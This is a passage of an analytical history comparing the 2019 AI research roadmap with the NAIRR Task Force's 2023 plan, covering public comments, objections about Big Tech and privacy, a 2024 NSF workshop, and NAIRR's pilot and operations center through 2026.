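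Li connects the two accounts. She co-chaired the roadmap's workshop on self-aware learning in January 2019 and was promoting the research cloud by the end of that year, so she could have taken part of the idea from the roadmap's discussions. But she and Etchemendy did not mention the roadmap in their March 2020 call, and they put computing power and government data first, while Gil and Selman had given computing only a few lines. Li could also have learned from her own work at Stanford and Google how few computers academics had. Stanford's proposal, as the commission reshaped it, is enough to explain the NAIRR that Congress defined.

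### Who reached the Task Force

NSF and OSTP announced the Task Force's 12 members on June 10, 2021. They included Li, whose part in the roadmap Wright pointed out. Her membership is weak evidence of the roadmap's influence, since co-writing the Stanford proposal already made her an obvious choice. Andrew Moore of Google, a former member of the commission, was also on the Task Force. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF, one of the two co-chairs, had been acting head of NSF's computing directorate when the institutes program began. That directorate had supported the roadmap, so he was probably familiar with it. NSF's announcement did not mention the roadmap.

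The Task Force also heard from people connected with the roadmap. Tom Dietterich, who had co-chaired the January 2019 workshop with Li, briefed it in February 2022, though he may have been invited solely because he was a leading researcher in machine learning. Ian Foster, a member of CCC's council, spoke at the Task Force's third meeting. According to Wright's *Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force Meeting* (2021), he discussed a newer CCC paper, *A National Discovery Cloud*. CCC was therefore promoting more than one plan for research computing.

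The clearest route for the roadmap's ideas was a request for information, a formal call for public comments. OSTP's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021) lists a comment period of July 23 to October 1, 2021. CCC, its industry counterpart CRA-Industry, and AAAI jointly sent one of the 84 responses. Bradley, Bliss and colleagues (2021), including Selman, who was by then AAAI's president, signed the response and stated that it drew on the discussions behind the roadmap.

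They asked the Task Force to take a "broader perspective" than shared computers and stored data. Fixed datasets, they argued, could only be a starting point for AI that learns by interacting with people and its surroundings, because such a system has to help decide what data to collect next. They proposed three kinds of shared facility:

- An AI-ready research hospital, like the roadmap's, would be open to AI researchers around the country, who would probably work with its clinicians remotely.
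- A materials science facility would let AI systems choose and run experiments in the search for new materials.
- A robotics facility would support research on robots that help people with daily living.

Much of the rest also came from the roadmap. When OSTP and NSF asked what capabilities a shared computing system would need, Bradley and colleagues answered that the government should create something like the National AI Research Centers, with ten-year funding commitments. When asked about priorities, they listed open platforms first, followed by interdisciplinary research, the future of work, and training. These proposals were reasonable, but they only partly answered questions about a computing service.

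The response was specific on some points that Gil and Selman's roadmap had left open. It suggested that NAIRR be run by an organization like XSEDE, the NSF program that gave researchers access to supercomputers at several sites. NAIRR would place computers near the data and send the few jobs that needed an enormous machine to the Department of Energy. Unlike XSEDE, it would have a regular budget for new hardware and software. The response also called for restrictions to vary by dataset and to apply equally to results derived from each dataset. That is a more workable answer to the conflict between privacy and openness than the roadmap gave.

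The response was more favorable to companies than Gil and Selman had been, who had complained that companies kept the best resources to themselves. Bradley and colleagues wrote that commercial clouds had capabilities that "could not be rivalled by government-funded alternatives," and warned against wasteful public spending on substitutes. They still wanted researchers to be able to use several clouds so that no single provider could lock them in. CRA-Industry helped write the response, which may explain the change, though by 2021 few universities could have built a rival to Amazon's or Google's cloud anyway.

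Gil's institute at the University of Southern California answered a second request for information in 2022. That request concerned how to carry out the Task Force's initial findings and recommendations, as a trade group's June 30 letter in OSTP's *NAIRR RFI 2022 Responses* (2022) shows. Comments at that stage could improve the plan but were less likely to change its basic purpose.

Despite these contacts, the notes to the Task Force's final report do not cite the roadmap, and neither Gil nor Selman is on the report's lists of members, briefers and consulted experts. This suggests that the members did not regard the roadmap as one of their main sources, even though at least one of them had helped to write it. It does not mean that the Task Force ignored Gil and Selman, since Selman had signed the joint response.

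The Task Force also gave a different reason for public spending than Gil and Selman had. In *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022), it traced NAIRR to the order from Congress and argued that the country needed its "full and diverse talent" in AI, which required wider access to resources. Gil and Selman had wanted more diversity as well, but they argued for infrastructure mainly because some experiments were impossible without new facilities. An AI-ready hospital, for example, was meant to make new research methods possible, whereas a cloud account can widen access to existing ones.

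The hospital and robotics facility requested in the joint response are therefore the best test of whether the roadmap changed the Task Force's thinking, because neither Stanford nor the commission had asked for them. Both had already asked for computing, data and user support, so finding those in the final plan would tell us little about the roadmap's influence.

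## NAIRR as planned and built, compared with the roadmap

The NAIRR Task Force's final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023), proposes a national service for sharing computers and data. It includes neither the AI-ready hospital nor the robotics facility that the joint response had requested. The closest match is a sentence that lists "living laboratories" among the forms a testbed can take. The Task Force had dozens of other comments to weigh and no duty to adopt this one, but the omission is evidence against the roadmap's influence.

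### The January 2023 plan

The Task Force designed NAIRR as a federation. Universities, national laboratories and companies would provide the computers, datasets, software and testbeds, and researchers would reach them through a single web portal. An independent, non-government operator would run the portal, write the rules for access and help users, but would leave the hardware to the providers. Most Task Force members chose NSF to fund and oversee the operator. Senior officials from several agencies would form a steering committee to set NAIRR's direction and choose providers, because the members feared that a single agency would neglect researchers outside its own mission. Gil and Selman had left open who would run their platforms.

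Most users would come from universities, nonprofits, government agencies and small businesses with federal research grants. Someone who needed about $1,000 worth of computing would fill in a simple form and get an answer within two weeks. Larger requests would go to review panels that met every quarter. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their own research grants.

NAIRR would start with two zones. NAIRR-Open would prioritize ease of use and suit classrooms and most research. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as health records, under stricter controls.

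The work would have four phases. In the first, lasting about a year, Congress would authorize and fund NAIRR, and NSF would choose the operator. In the second, the operator would hire staff, write policies and connect the first providers. In the third, researchers would get a basic service within 21 months of the launch. The full system would be running by the fourth year. Meanwhile, a pilot could give researchers access to existing computers.

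The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the shared resources, in rounds of $750 million every two years. Each resource would last six years, so every round would renew about a third of the system. The operator would need about $60 million a year, and outside evaluators another $5 million.

At first, that money would buy enough computing for 50,000 people to each have 1,000 hours on a machine with four GPUs, or about six weeks of nonstop use. Capacity would later triple, to serve 150,000. Alternatively, the full system could serve 75,000 people and let up to 120 teams a year work on models the size of GPT-3. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so the model was already old when the plan came out, and companies now train far more demanding ones.

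The figure of 150,000 users also looks optimistic. The Task Force based its cost estimate on one agency's computing from 2016 to 2021, and found that meeting demand from about 19,000 users would have cost over $1 billion, or $53,000 each. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve roughly 42,000 people. Reaching 150,000 would require much cheaper computing or much less use per person.

### How the two designs differ

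| | Roadmap (2019) | Task Force plan (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | One component of the platforms, with no amount given | The core of the system, with targets for hours and users |
| Data | Openly licensed, AI-ready datasets and a public knowledge network | A catalog and shared repositories, in open and secure zones |
| Testbeds | New ones for conversation, personal assistants and robots | Connections to testbeds that the operator selects |
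| Challenges | Recurring competitions with rules set by researchers | Competitions mentioned as one kind of testbed |
| Research centers | Multi-university centers at $100 million a year each | None |
| Real-world laboratories | AI-ready hospitals, homes, schools and other sites | None |
| Engineers | 200 at each center and 100–200 at each laboratory | Support staff at the operator and the providers |
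| Training | AI courses at every level, fellowships and technician programs | Training in the use of NAIRR and a catalog of teaching materials |

NAIRR's planned budget is about $433 million a year, enough to fund just over four of the roadmap's centers. Four centers would have about 3,400 people, while NAIRR at full size would serve 150,000. The annual cost would be roughly $2,900 per NAIRR user, compared with $118,000 per person at a center.

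For a student who needs a few GPUs to finish a thesis, NAIRR is a much better use of the money than the roadmap's plan. It would do little for an experiment in a working hospital, which also needs patients and permanent engineering staff. The Task Force wanted the operator to have a stable, expert staff, but mainly to run a service for everyone. It budgeted $15 million a year for training and user support, or about $100 per user once NAIRR reached full size, though providers would also have support staff.

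The two plans are closest on data. The Task Force wanted some datasets to be "analysis-ready," with a standard structure and a record of where the data came from and how people had used it. This is nearly the same as what the roadmap calls "AI-ready." Researchers who cleaned or documented data for others could earn recognition or better access to NAIRR.

The Task Force improved on the roadmap in two ways. It used two zones to settle how to handle sensitive data, which the roadmap had left open. It also planned for the operator to remove datasets with legal or ethical problems from normal use, and to archive retired datasets so that researchers could study their biases.

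### Objections and replies

The most fundamental objection was that NAIRR would send public money to the companies whose dominance it was supposed to offset. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study AI's effects on society, raised it in a joint comment to the Task Force. According to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, they argued that shared infrastructure would subsidize the technology giants that control it, and they wanted the launch paused. In its summary, the AI Now Institute wrote that NAIRR "falls far short" of democratizing AI.

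Representatives of Google and IBM replied in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR* that they would have no monopoly if NAIRR used several cloud providers. Their reply addresses a narrower objection than the critics had raised, because several large companies could still share the money.

The Task Force heard from the critics' side. Its members consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now, and the founder of Data & Society, danah boyd, spoke at a public meeting. The Task Force went ahead with the resource, but planned for at least 18 providers, with university machines as well as commercial clouds, and capped each award at $200 million. It left the balance between public and commercial computing to later competitions, so the plan set no firm limit on the companies' share. One member, Andrew Moore, was an executive at Google Cloud, which could have competed for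 the money.

The objection came up again after the pilot began, when Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was skeptical of NAIRR's goals in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). It was weaker by then because companies were also contributing resources to the pilot. But researchers who build their work on donated tools may find it hard to stop using them, so the worry about dependence remains.

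Privacy was another concern, because some of the most useful government data is about people. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology were all among the groups whose comments OSTP and NSF published. The Task Force answered with a set of controls called the Five Safes:

- Safe projects and safe people: reviewers approve the research and the researchers, who sign agreements and complete training.
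- Safe settings: the work takes place on a central, monitored platform.
- Safe data: the operator protects records against attempts to identify the people in them.
- Safe outputs: staff check results before they leave the platform.

An ethics board would also advise the operator, and every user would repeat privacy training each year. These protections are reasonable but take time to set up. The Task Force expected NAIRR to open with only unrestricted data, so researchers would wait longest for the kind of records an AI-ready hospital was meant to provide.

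Other commenters questioned whether computing should come first. The consulting firm Accenture wanted to put data first because the national laboratories already offered researchers advanced computing. Cary, in *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, supported NAIRR but wanted it to focus on people the market serves badly, including students who need more than companies' free tools. The Task Force planned to give priority to academic researchers, pay particular attention to underserved communities, and keep small requests simple. These measures may not be enough to broaden access, because most users of NSF's earlier shared systems came from the universities that already did the most research.

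### Gil's 2024 workshop

In May 2024, four months after the NAIRR pilot opened, Gil and Shantenu Jha of Rutgers University co-chaired a two-day NSF workshop on the resources that AI researchers needed. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reported eight findings from it. These are based on the experience of the AI and computing experts who took part, most of whom would benefit from more resources, but many of the findings are specific enough to be useful.

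The familiar findings were that national spending had not kept up with the field, universities had very unequal access, and the need for larger resources extended well beyond generative AI. The more surprising ones explained why AI researchers often avoid the existing national computers. Many are unaware of them or think learning to use them is not worth the effort. They prefer a small cluster of their own, which is always available, and choose research questions it can handle. Graduate students then maintain the machines, replacing failed parts and updating software when they could be doing research.

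Publication habits add to the problem. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, with frequent deadlines, and often have to run new experiments at short notice. But to use a national computer, they usually have to write a proposal predicting what they will do and find, then wait in a queue. Gil and Jha wanted it to be easy to move software from a laboratory's own machines to national ones, and wrote that researchers would need guarantees of service before they relied on national systems.

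This is a practical criticism of the Task Force's plan, though Gil and Jha did not present it as one. Panels that meet quarterly suit a field with slow journals better than one with constant deadlines. The Task Force saw part of the problem, since it wanted users to be able to request more computing when their estimates proved wrong.

Gil and Jha also found that computing centers tend to associate AI with enormous training runs, while most academic projects need small or medium amounts of computing. This finding supports the Task Force's decision to plan for many users with modest needs, and weakens the case for the machine it wanted for training trillion-parameter models.

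The workshop's ten recommendations included a standing body to plan national AI resources, pilot projects to learn what researchers need, and clear criteria for AI-ready data. Gil and Jha asked for tools to automate parts of research, grants to turn prototypes into dependable national services, and a plan for long-term funding. They also wanted universities to buy and share equipment.

These requests were much more modest than those of 2019. Computing, a minor item in the roadmap, was now first on the list of priorities. Trained models had become a resource in their own right. Six of the ten kinds of research the participants described involved generative AI. Gil and Jha noted that paid access to a company's closed model was no substitute for having the model itself.

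Testbeds in real-world environments were still among the priorities, but none of the ten headline recommendations was for large research centers or AI-ready hospitals. Gil may have still wanted them, since the workshop was meant to help plan NAIRR, a narrower purpose than the roadmap's. But by 2024 her public requests resembled the Task Force's plan more than her own earlier one.

### From the pilot to December 2026

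NSF and other agencies opened the pilot in January 2024. By September 2026, according to NSF, it had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private-sector partners, including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, counted about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. NSF also selected ten datasets to add to the pilot. NSF says the pilot has supported thousands of people, compared with the 50,000 that the Task Force wanted to serve at the start of regular operations.

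The pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF began looking for a permanent operator in September 2025 with a call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego to lead the NAIRR Operations Center, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. They will build the national portal, coordinate providers, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the long-term system. Much of this work belongs to the second phase of the Task Force's plan, which was supposed to begin about a year after the launch.

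The two universities that now run NAIRR were obvious candidates, with decades of experience running shared computers, but both also had people on the Task Force that planned it. Michael Norman was a professor at UC San Diego, and Dan Stanzione heads the Texas center. Frank Würthwein, who will direct the operations center, briefed the Task Force in 2021.

The operations center has much less money than the Task Force thought an operator would need. Bruch reported an award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted about $60 million a year, including $10 million for the portal and for connecting resources.

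NAIRR's stated goals have also changed. The Task Force's four goals were innovation, diversity of talent, capacity and trustworthy AI. Bruch's 2026 list omits diversity and includes faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, and AI that is secure and easier to interpret.

Two related programs now cover other parts of the plan. In July 2026 NSF announced $83 million in awards for data systems that would complement NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) reported that one of the two awards in the largest category went to the National Data Platform, which UC San Diego also leads. The other went to a project led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin. According to CHTC (2026), a computing center at the University of Wisconsin, the project will connect data repositories with computing resources, including NAIRR. Of everything built so far, these systems come closest to the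 roadmap's open platforms, although they are for scientific data in general.

The second program is a $100 million effort to create regional AI hubs. According to *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each, typically over five years. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and training. Universities, states, companies and donors must fund the computers, data, software and cloud services.

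This reverses the Task Force's budget, which allotted about 85% of the money to the resources themselves. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, defended the approach in NSF's announcement, saying regional partners could together reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. That may be true in states with rich universities and willing donors. States without them could struggle to qualify, even though NSF started the program because access to AI infrastructure was so uneven.

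The hubs revive one of the roadmap's neglected ideas, providing universities with technical staff. NSF will pay for system administrators, software engineers and specialists who work closely with scientists, and it wants the hubs to train students for these jobs. But the largest hub award is $2.4 million a year, far too little to pay the engineering staff of one of the roadmap's centers.

The operations center, the data awards and the hubs total $218 million, about a twelfth of the Task Force's $2.6 billion. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the pilot's donated resources and the supercomputers NSF already funds, and the hubs and data systems are separate programs that also serve other purposes.

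The Task Force had asked Congress to authorize and fund NAIRR, and drafted a bill for it. It is unclear whether Congress has done either. NSF mentioned no authorizing law or dedicated appropriation when it announced the operations center, and an NSF award funds the center. GovExec described NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, but the award that pays for its operator lasts five years.
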